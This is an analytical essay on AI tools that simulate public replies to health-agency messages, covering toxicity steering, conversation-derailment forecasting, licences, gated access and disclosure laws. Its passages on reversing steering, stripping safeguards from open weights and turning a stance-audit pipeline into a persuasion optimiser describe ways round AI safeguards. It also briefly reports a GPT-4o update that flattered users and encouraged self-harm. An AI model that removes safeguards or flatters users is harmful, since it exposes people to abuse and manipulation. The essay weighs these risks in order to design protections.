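where x is the list of activations, v is the toxicity direction (with length 1) and α is the strength of the steering. The amount of toxicity that the probe reads from x falls by α. No retraining is needed, and the developer can change α at any time.

A model has to represent far more concepts than it has activations, so their directions overlap, and steering against one concept can weaken others. If another concept has direction w, steering lowers its reading by α(v · w). Suppose w represents criticism of an official and α is 1.5. If v · w is 0.8, the reading for criticism falls by 1.2, and the model may stop criticising officials as well as insulting them. If v · w is 0.1, the reading falls by only 0.15.

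Li and colleagues suspected that models trained on clean text represent toxicity poorly, along a direction that overlaps heavily with those of other features. They first tested the idea on a tiny model that had to represent 12 features with 4 numbers. When they added training examples of a rare feature, its direction overlapped less with the others.

### The 4chan experiment

The team then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version was trained on the same amount of text from C4, with 4chan posts added to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the total. The posts came from the dataset Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan.

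For steering, they trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and steered the 30 heads whose probes were most accurate. The models then continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, and Perspective scored the results, here on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured the models' loss on ordinary web text to see how much the steering damaged their predictions.

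| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic without steering, but much less toxic than the clean model when both were steered. The steered model was least toxic when about 10% of its training data came from 4chan. Toxicity rose again at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered clean model.

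Strong steering gave the 10% model the lowest toxicity but raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the model gave the real next token only a little over half the probability it had given before (e^−0.61 ≈ 0.54). A reply generator that predicts text this much worse would probably also be worse at imitating the public. But the 4chan data still helped when the models had similar losses. With medium steering, the 10% model had a toxicity of 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model needed strong steering to get down to 19.82, at a loss of 2.88.

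The added posts also helped when the models trained further on pairs of better and worse answers, a common method. Toxicity was then 38.86 for the clean model and 27.45 for the 10% model. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the two models scored nearly the same (39.27 and 37.62).

These models were tiny by current standards, with at most 25.7 billion tokens of training text. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share of toxic data for their own models by experiment, so the 10% figure shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

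The experiment's goal was also different, because Li and colleagues wanted as little toxicity as possible, while a preview tool should produce as much as the real replies contain. In principle, a developer could adjust α until simulated replies were toxic as often as real ones. This is more flexible than deleting surplus toxic replies, but it has the same weakness with unusually provocative messages.

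The same control could make a model more toxic, since someone who can subtract αv from the activations can also add it. The team didn't test this, but they cite research showing that a similar shift can undo the detoxification achieved by training on pairs of answers. Anyone who obtained the 10% model could also just switch off the steering, which would leave it more toxic than a model trained on clean data. Steering is a reasonable safeguard when the developer runs the model and controls the setting, but a poor one when people can download the model.

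### Predicting an attack from a civil beginning

A forecasting model can estimate how likely a conversation is to turn hostile without writing any of it. Much of this research builds on a task that *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced using discussions between Wikipedia editors. The dataset contained 1,270 conversations that began politely, paired so that both came from the same discussion page but only one ended in a personal attack. The task was to predict which one from the first comment and first reply in each.

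The model used 50 features of politeness and phrasing. Conversations that opened with direct questions, or with sentences starting with "you", were more likely to end in an attack. Greetings, thanks and hedges such as "I think" were more common in conversations that stayed civil. The model was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding Perspective's toxicity scores for the two comments raised this to 64.9%, and human volunteers reached 72%.

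Later research used a more realistic version of the task, in which a model reads a conversation comment by comment and can raise an alarm at any point before the attack. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 19,578 conversations from r/changemyview, half of which ended with a comment that moderators had removed for rudeness or hostility. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, was right 71.0% of the time but raised false alarms in 34.2% of the conversations that stayed civil.

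Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, reduced the false alarms by sometimes delaying the alarm. When the risk of an attack passes the alarm threshold, their program generates ten possible next comments and recalculates the risk after each. If at least eight bring the risk back below the threshold, the program waits for the next real comment. Waiting at random reduced false alarms by less and made the forecasts less accurate, so the generated comments contained useful information.

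The team also had nine volunteers do the same task as a game:

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Attacks predicted | Civil conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, as in the 2025 tests | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
| Gemma 2 with the waiting rule | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Volunteers in their second round | about 70% | 55.6% | 15.6% |

The volunteers' figures, which come from only 90 judgements, suggest that people do about as well as the model overall but wrongly flag fewer civil conversations. The waiting rule likewise made the model raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

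These accuracy figures would be misleading in everyday use because half of the test conversations ended in an attack. If only 5% did, nearly nine in ten alarms from Gemma 2 with the waiting rule would be false.

### Forecasts that generate attacks internally

Like the waiting rule, the system in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) depends on a reply generator to make its forecasts. It writes five continuations of a conversation, has a classifier judge whether each one leads to an attack, and takes a majority vote. On the Wikipedia conversations, this was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% when a model of the same type predicted the outcome directly.

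To build it, the researchers had to fine-tune a model on conversations that included attacks, because models with built-in safety training seldom wrote offensive comments. This supports the case for keeping toxicity, since a generator that never writes an attack can't help forecast one. But a tool that shows users only a forecast may still contain a dangerous generator. The team published their models. Their ethics section discusses the risk that moderators could use the method for censorship, but not that someone could use the generator to write attacks.

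Most of these systems also wouldn't help an agency that hasn't posted its message yet, because they need a conversation already under way. When the Columbia researchers gave their models only the first two comments, none was right more than 56.4% of the time. *Forecasting the presence and intensity of hostility on Instagram* (2018) did better, using early, non-hostile comments on a post to predict whether a hostile one would arrive ten or more hours later. Its model ranked a post that later drew hostility above one that didn't about 82% of the time. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) used the first ten replies to predict whether the rest of a conversation would be unusually toxic, and suggested such forecasts for news outlets that can't monitor every thread. A health agency could use them to decide which of its posts need a moderator that evening, but not to choose between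 two drafts.

Some newer systems do start from a message alone. *SCRAG* (2025) forecasts how a community will respond to a hypothetical post, and its intended users include public relations specialists. It gives a language model recent news and other material, which addresses the problem Sanders and colleagues had with events after their training data ended. *From Individuals to Crowds* (2025) predicts the distribution of positive and negative responses to a new topic, but it still has to generate a reply for each user and then combine the replies' sentiment scores.

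A developer could avoid generating replies by training a model to read a draft message and output only the share of replies expected to be toxic. The training examples would be past messages, each paired with the measured toxicity of its real replies. Such a model would be nearly useless to a harasser because it couldn't write insults.

### What a communications officer loses with only a score

Suppose this model forecasts that 20% of the replies to each of two drafts will be hostile. People may be angry at the first because they fear a side effect it doesn't mention, and at the second because they think a politician dictated it. The officer could fix the first by adding a sentence about safety. The second might need a different spokesperson, or the officer might decide that no wording would help. Because the forecast is the same for both drafts, it can't help the officer decide what to do.

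A score also can't show whether the anger is about the draft. Some people will insult a health agency whatever it posts, and an officer who sees only the number may keep rewording a good message to please them. Comparing the forecast with the level of hostility the agency usually receives would help, but it still wouldn't reveal anyone's objections.

### Scores with paraphrased concerns

A compromise would be to generate the replies, score them, and show the officer the scores along with polite paraphrases of the concerns. For a draft that calls vaccination a duty, the display might look like this (the numbers are invented):

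| Concern | Replies out of 30 | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should be forced to get vaccinated | 10 | 5 |
| The vaccine is unsafe | 9 | 4 |
| Support for vaccination | 8 | 0 |
| Abuse with no stated objection | 3 | 3 |

The officer would learn what people object to and which objection makes them angriest, without reading any insults. The display would also be much less useful for harassment than a list of finished replies.

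Software can already do the paraphrasing in simple cases. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) includes an example in which someone tells another person that they made a mistake and adds an obscene insult. The paraphrase, "You made a mistake," keeps the objection and removes only the insult.

Other replies are harder to paraphrase. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to rewrite toxic texts and found that some couldn't be made polite without changing their meaning. The model also refused to rewrite some texts, even after the researchers tried a second prompt. A preview tool that dropped these replies would have the same fault as one that filters out abuse, so the example has a row for abuse with no stated objection. The count should also include replies that the model refused to paraphrase.

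Paraphrases tend to be too mild as well. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) reports that even the strongest models struggled to keep a writer's emotional tone and became too polite. The paper's examples already excluded hate speech and attacks on people's identity. A display should therefore take its scores from the original replies, not the paraphrases.

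Hiding the replies also makes the model's mistakes harder to notice. An officer who reads a crude caricature of a Republican, or several demands for approval of an Indian vaccine in reply to a European agency, may realise that something has gone wrong. A paraphrase could make the caricature look like a reasonable, widely shared concern. Someone should compare a sample of the raw replies with their paraphrases, and the officer should be able to open a reply when its exact wording matters.

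Researchers have tested some parts of this design with users. ConvoWizard (Tran and colleagues) shows people in an online discussion how likely it is to turn hostile, and whether the reply they are drafting would raise or lower the tension, without showing them any imagined insults. Kim and colleagues report that 62% of users in a study of the tool said false alarms were a common problem. *Needling Through the Threads* (2025) tested a tool for navigating long Reddit discussions, which is closer to a display of many people's concerns. The researchers also paraphrased users' comments, but only for publication, to protect privacy. They checked that each paraphrase stayed about as toxic as the original, whereas an agency would want the paraphrases to be less toxic.

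Neither project tested whether communications staff make better decisions with paraphrased concerns than with raw replies. An agency could test this by giving one group of staff the display of paraphrased concerns and another the raw replies. A third group should see only the draft, because experienced staff may already know what people will object to. Before each message goes out, all three groups would predict the main objections and the share of hostile replies, and the agency would compare their predictions with what people actually wrote.

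## Access limits, licences, platform terms and laws

A developer who keeps toxicity in a reply generator, even behind a display of polite paraphrases, still has to decide who can get hold of the model. Sanders and colleagues only stated that they did not condone harmful use. Other developers have tried licences, registration, private servers and leaving out a part. These are the main options:

| Restriction | What it prevents | Who enforces it | Misuse it would miss |
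|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended use | Nothing, since it is only advice | Nobody | Anyone who ignores it |
| Licence banning harmful uses | Listed uses, such as harassment | The licensor, if necessary in court | Anonymous users and people the licensor can't afford to sue |
| Gated access | Downloads without approval | The developer or the hosting site | Applicants who lie, and leaked copies |
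| Hosted service with logging | Downloads of the model, and uses the operator notices and blocks | The operator | Approved users who copy out replies |
| Withholding a component | Use of the missing part | Nobody | Anyone who can rebuild the part |

### UserLM-8b, a public model with a warning

Microsoft released UserLM-8b with little more than a statement of intended use. The model writes the human side of a conversation with a chat assistant, so that developers can test assistants without recruiting people. To build it, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025, *Flipping the Dialogue*) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT, training it to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's.

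UserLM-8b starts from the base model because that version imitated people better, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On one set of test conversations, UserLM-8b's perplexity was 14.92, or 7.42 when given the user's goal. A version that started from the instruction-tuned Llama had a perplexity of 27.25.

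The choice of simulated user also changed the test results. GPT-4o scored 74.6 on coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4 when UserLM-8b did. No real people attempted the same tasks, so we can't tell which score is closer to what GPT-4o would get with real users. But a cooperative simulator can make a product look better than a difficult one does.

In their ethics statement, Naous and colleagues warn that the model may be more prone to toxic language than an instruction-tuned one. They infer this from the base model and don't report a measured rate. They also say that current detectors don't easily recognise its output as machine-written. One detector rated its messages 80% likely on average to be human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's imitations.

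Microsoft nevertheless let anyone download the model. Its model card says the release is for research and advises against commercial or real-world use without further testing. The section on out-of-scope uses warns that people who want a helpful assistant will be disappointed, but doesn't mention harassment or fake accounts. The four guardrails the card recommends deal with matters like message length and repetition, not abuse. The card also includes working code for generating text, which Microsoft had withheld when it released DialoGPT in 2019.

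The card listed 3,467 downloads in a month, 21 compressed versions and two further fine-tuned models. One compressed copy, Liodon AI's *UserLM 8b imatrix GGUF*, had 576 downloads in a month, and one version of it needs only about 7 gigabytes of memory. Microsoft promises to update its page if it learns of undesired behaviour, but updating the page would not change the copies.

Releasing UserLM-8b probably added little to anyone's ability to harass people, because it was trained on messages from people asking a chatbot for help and its base model was already public. The same terms would be much less adequate for a model trained on furious replies to named officials.

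### Safeguards once the weights are public

Anyone who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it without the developer's involvement. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why most safeguards then fail. Users can switch off a filter that runs alongside the model, and they can undo safeguards built into the model by training it further. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to remove such safeguards.

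A developer also can't recall public weights. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering whole fields of science or engineering out of the training data can make a model resist later attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, but that filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, doesn't have this effect. That fits the experiment by Feldman and colleagues, in which a small set of tweets was enough to make GPT-2 hostile. A model can learn to be rude from far less text than it needs to learn virology. Developers who publish a carefully cleaned reply generator should therefore expect that someone can make it abusive.

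### Licences that ban harmful uses

Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, let people use and share a model for any purpose the licence doesn't ban. Anyone who shares the model, or a modified version of it, must apply the same bans. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. The licence forbids using BLOOM to harass, disparage or impersonate others, or to produce posts without a clear notice that a machine wrote them. Those terms would prohibit most of the fake comments described in OpenAI's reports.

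They would fit a preview tool less well. A health agency that generates insults about its own director and reads them in private isn't harassing anyone, but a cautious lawyer might worry that it is breaking the ban on disparagement. A licence for a preview tool should instead forbid publishing the replies or sending them to people who haven't agreed to see them, as frzr-labs did with Yotsuba.

Image generators provide some discouraging evidence on licence compliance. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image model of its time, came out in 2022 under a RAIL that forbids exploiting or harming minors. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of open image models of this type have since become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This doesn't show how often people break such licences overall, but it does show that a licence won't stop people who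 are already willing to commit a serious crime. Someone who harasses officials from anonymous accounts is unlikely to worry more about breaking a licence.

A licence has more influence on people who have a reputation and money to lose. A marketing company might decide against flooding a rival's page with generated complaints if its lawyers saw that the model's licence banned the practice. This works only if the terms stay with the model when it is copied. The page for Liodon AI's copy of UserLM-8b lists the licence as "other", and a downloader can't tell from that label what is allowed.

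### Gated access

X's control over developers' access to its posts is an existing example of gated access. Its *Developer Policy* requires applicants to describe their intended use in writing. The description is binding, and developers must get approval before changing the use. X can monitor developers and suspend or revoke their access.

Revoking access works well for X because developers who use its data have to keep returning to its servers for new posts. It works badly for a downloaded model because the user never needs to contact the model's developer again. The model's developer can demand that a rule-breaker delete the file but can't check whether they have.

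Gates also leak. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it on 4chan as a torrent. The danger grows with the number of recipients. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the model, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is about 10% for ten recipients and 63% for a hundred. Gated access is therefore most useful when the developer approves few people, and less useful for a model that thousands of people have good reasons to use.

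### Keeping the model on a server

A hosted service gives users the model's output but not its weights. The operator can check customers' identities, watch for misuse and close accounts. Investigators can also use its logs to trace an abusive comment, as OpenAI did when it matched posts on public sites to prompts in ChatGPT. The operator of a preview tool could admit only health agency staff and record who generated each reply.

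A limit on volume high enough for legitimate use would still allow some misuse. An officer who previews ten drafts a day, with 30 replies to each, needs 300 replies. The operators of Trolling Stone wanted 20 posts a day from each fake account, so 300 replies would supply 15 accounts.

Limiting what users can put in would be more effective. The service could accept only drafts for the agency's own account and reject any text that someone else has already posted. An employee could no longer paste in a critic's post and collect insults to send back, although rewording the post might get around the check. The employee could still generate friendly replies to the agency's own announcement and post them from fake accounts, which neither this check nor a toxicity filter would catch. Logs might reveal this, but only if somebody outside the agency can read them. The logs would contain unpublished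 health warnings, so the operator would have to protect the logs and delete them after a set time.

### The stance audit and its missing component

In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a simulated user's stance changes, and said they had withheld anything designed for persuasion. A language model read 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama, each without the user's last message, and judged whether the user was for, against or neutral towards the AI model discussed. Its judgement matched the one made from the full conversation 77.6% of the time.

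The researchers then had a model rewrite the last message from somebody else in the thread and repeated the simulation. The average stance before rewriting was 0.179 on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (for).

| Change to the other person's message | Change in average simulated stance |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.007 |
| Clearer explanation | +0.031 |
| Extra arguments | +0.080 |
| Replacement with a meme | +0.088 |

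Zhang and colleagues report the last two changes as increases of 44.8% and 49.3%. These percentages are large because the starting value was so close to zero, and each change is only about 4% of the full scale. The ranking held in another 1,200 conversations on subjects such as nuclear energy and the keto diet. The researchers say they measured changes in the simulation, not in anyone's opinion.

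They acknowledge that others could use the method to write persuasive messages or fabricate public opinion. Their safeguard is to release no component "optimized for persuasion beyond the auditing pipeline itself". But that exception covers most of what a manipulator would need. The pipeline already rewrites messages and measures the effect on simulated users, and the researchers published their prompts and a link to the code. To turn it into an optimiser, someone would generate many versions of a message m, calculate the average simulated stance

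S(m) = (1/N) × Σᵢ s(uᵢ, m)

over N users, where s(uᵢ, m) is the stance of user i after reading m, and keep the version with the highest S. That takes a few lines of code. It might not persuade real people, but the withheld component wouldn't be the obstacle.

Withholding part of a system works better when that part is secret or hard to reproduce. Kilcher's bot code took substantial engineering, whereas the DialoGPT script was easy to replace. The parts of a reply generator most worth withholding are the trained weights and any collection of replies that others can't easily gather.

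### X's ban on training

Platforms control those collections, and their terms have become much stricter since 2022. X's developer agreement now forbids using its API or content "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train*, dates the ban to June 4, 2025, and suggests that X wanted to protect the commercial value of its posts. X's *Restricted use cases* exempts only Grok.

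A team that wanted to rebuild the 2022 health tool would probably break this rule. Researchers commonly use "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that others can adapt, which includes GPT-2 and certainly a modern replacement such as Qwen3 8B. The agreement's list of definitions doesn't include the term, so the team could argue that it doesn't cover something as small and old as GPT-2, but the argument would be weak. Without X's permission, the team would breach the contract, and X could cut off its access or sue.

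Even with permission, the new collection would differ from the old one. X still lets researchers share tweets' identification numbers, as Sanders and colleagues did, but anyone who uses them to fetch the text later won't get tweets that X or their writers have since deleted. X also requires developers to delete stored posts that disappear from the site. Moderators and embarrassed users are especially likely to delete abuse, so a team that obeys the rule will end up with tweets that are more polite, overall, than what the public originally wrote.

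Other designs have problems too:

- **Prompting without training.** The ban doesn't mention putting posts into a prompt, but X's licence covers only uses that it has explicitly approved. Its rules also forbid inferring a user's political affiliation or profiling individuals, so an agency couldn't copy the design in which Nudo and colleagues gave each user a political score.
- **Forecasting a score.** A simple statistical model trained from scratch is probably not a foundation model, although a fine-tuned BERT might be. X also requires written permission for services that try to identify posts that break its policies, which may include a service that counts abusive replies.
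- **Research access under EU law.** The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a separate route to X's data, but only to study systemic risks in the European Union. A study of how fake replies spread might qualify. Running a preview tool for an agency's press office almost certainly wouldn't.

The training ban is poorly suited to preventing abuse. It forbids both a health agency from training a private forecaster and someone else from training a harassment bot, and the agency is more likely to obey. Other X rules address the misuse more directly. Automated accounts must identify themselves as bots and name who is responsible for them, and nobody may send users automated replies without their explicit consent. Those rules would forbid covert bots like Kilcher's, but X can enforce them only if it detects the bots.

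### Reddit's terms

Reddit tightened access to its data in April 2023. US congresswoman Zoe Lofgren (2024) wrote to the company that the change was aimed at large AI companies but had also limited independent researchers, whose access Reddit had promised to keep free. Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024) reports that businesses must agree not to archive deleted posts or train AI that generates spam.

An undated post by the education researcher Stephen Downes quotes more specific developer terms from Reddit. They allowed academic research but forbade researchers to redistribute models trained on Reddit data. Reddit may have changed the wording since. Under those terms, a university could have built and tested a reply generator using Reddit posts, but giving it to a health agency or publishing it on Hugging Face would have counted as redistribution.

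Reddit has sued several companies, including the AI search company Perplexity, accusing them of taking its content without a licence, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). According to the complaint, the companies used large numbers of servers to imitate human visitors and get past Reddit's defences. A lawsuit like this can deter a company with assets, but it is little threat to somebody who downloads an old collection of posts and trains a model at home.

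### Disclosure laws

Government rules mostly aim to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The European Union's main rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied to developers and users of AI systems since August 2, 2026, as Daws (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, notes that these rules took effect even though the EU had put penalties for high-risk AI on hold. Chen (2026), in *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

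Three of the duties matter for generated replies. The first two fall on providers, meaning those who develop a system or have it developed under their own name. First, they must make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Second, they must mark generated text so that software can detect it. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives December 2, 2026 as the start of compulsory marking, apparently because systems already on the market had a few extra months. Third, organisations that publish generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

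Most of these duties don't apply to a private preview, because its user knows a program wrote the replies and nobody publishes them. But the marking duty doesn't depend on publication, so it probably applies to a company that sells a preview tool in the EU, and to an agency such as the ECDC that builds one for its own use. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, which would cover a university experiment but not a tool that a press office uses every day.

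Short replies are hard to mark as machine-generated. In one common method, the generating program secretly favours half of the vocabulary at each step, and a detector counts the tokens from that half. Ordinary text should contain about 10 favoured tokens in every 20. A marked 20-token reply might contain 15, but about 2% of human replies of that length would contain 15 or more by chance. The mark becomes clear only over many replies, and a person running an open model can leave it out.

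California's bot-disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. As passed, it forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying or selling something or to influence their vote. It doesn't cover a private preview, because no bot communicates with the public, or much of the misuse described earlier. Neither Kilcher's bots nor the Zurich team on r/changemyview were selling anything or campaigning in an election. The law also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated, so an operator who pastes in generated comments by hand may not be using one.

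Neither law would have prevented Grok's abuse in July 2025, because everyone who saw those posts could tell that a chatbot had written them. Disclosure protects people from being deceived about who is speaking, which is the main harm in a fake backlash, but it does little for a person threatened or insulted by a clearly labelled bot.

### Three preconditions for simulating the public

Most of these restrictions are meant to keep a tool away from outsiders who would misuse it. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, worry more about misuse by the institutions that are meant to have access. For example, a simulation of how immigrants respond to government policy could help officials design better services or find the most effective way to drive immigrants out. A register of approved users would not prevent the second use if the government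 were the approved user.

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using simulations in consequential decisions. Simulations of marginalised groups must not pass as neutral technical findings, the people being simulated must take part, and identifiable people must be accountable for the results. Luo and colleagues had large policy simulations in mind. A health agency previewing a tweet is a smaller case but still a useful test, because the agency might decide how to word a warning to millions of people based on 30 generated replies.

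A simulation meant to predict how a marginalised group will behave should have no significant role in policy unless its developers have checked it against that group's own accounts, collected calibration data with the group's help, and stated which differences within the group the simulation can't capture. Otherwise the developers should exclude the group and say so prominently.

The 2022 tool made no claims about particular groups, so a general preview would pass if the agency treated it as a preview of whoever tends to reply. It would fail if staff used it to find out what Black or immigrant communities think. Filters may have removed much of a group's dialect from the data, and if the group writes 2% of the replies, a preview of 30 replies has a 55% chance of including none from it. Sanders and colleagues suggested letting users choose a responder's age or region, which would require this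 kind of check for every group offered.

Affected communities should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, help validate it, and receive the results in plain language with a formal chance to contest them. Asking them for comments on a finished product isn't enough.

One objection is that nobody could get consent from everyone whose posts train the model. The two 2022 collections contain 131,340 responses, many from people who use pseudonyms or have since left the site. An agency couldn't automate the requests on X, which requires people's consent before anyone sends them automated messages.

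Training only on the posts of people who agreed would also distort the preview. Suppose that 40% of the replies are hostile, and that 5% of the hostile writers agree but 20% of the civil ones do. The hostile share of the remaining data would be

(0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.20) ≈ 14%.

The agency would have respected everyone's wishes and trained a model that badly underestimates public anger.

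The objection is strong against requiring individual consent, but Luo and colleagues ask for communities to have real influence over the simulation, which doesn't require every past poster to agree. An agency could recruit and pay a panel of perhaps 30 people who reply to its posts, including some of its harshest critics. They could help decide which topics to preview, point out caricatures, and challenge the agency's reading of the results. The panel couldn't review every tweet, so it would meet before launch and every few months afterwards.

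A panel still can't consent on behalf of everyone else. Posters may have given platforms legal permission without thinking about being imitated. Reddit's user agreement, as quoted in *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training* (Dr_Jeff, 2026), includes the right to train AI on what users post. To respect people who object, an agency could announce the tool, leave out usernames, and remove anyone's posts on request before the next round of training. If mostly hostile posters asked for removal, the agency would have to measure the resulting gap in the data and correct its forecasts.

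Luo and colleagues want a record of who commissioned a simulation, who chose the scenarios, who validated it and what it can't capture. They say that whoever commissions it shouldn't control the validation, and that affected people need a way to contest its use. They also ask developers to publish and update reports on how they built the simulation and how well it has worked in practice.

An agency could meet most of this at little cost by storing each draft with its forecast and the final message, naming the person who approved the change, and having an outside group compare the forecasts with the real replies. This record would help when an agency weakens an accurate warning because the forecast replies look unpleasant, a case the 2022 ethics statement didn't address. An auditor could see that "stay at home" had become "consider staying at home" after a forecast of angry replies, and ask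 who had judged the medical risk.

Giving affected people a way to complain is harder, because someone who caught an infection after reading the weaker warning would probably never know that a stronger draft existed. Publishing the drafts after a delay would help, though staff might then stop testing blunt messages in the tool.

Luo and colleagues expect voluntary rules to work fairly well because few people build simulations and policymakers will adopt them slowly. That may be true of government departments, but companies already sell simulated audiences for marketing, and people with no connection to policy download models like UserLM-8b thousands of times a month. Someone running fake accounts has no reason to accept any of the three preconditions, although a health agency may well accept them all because it has a reputation to protect and answers to the public.
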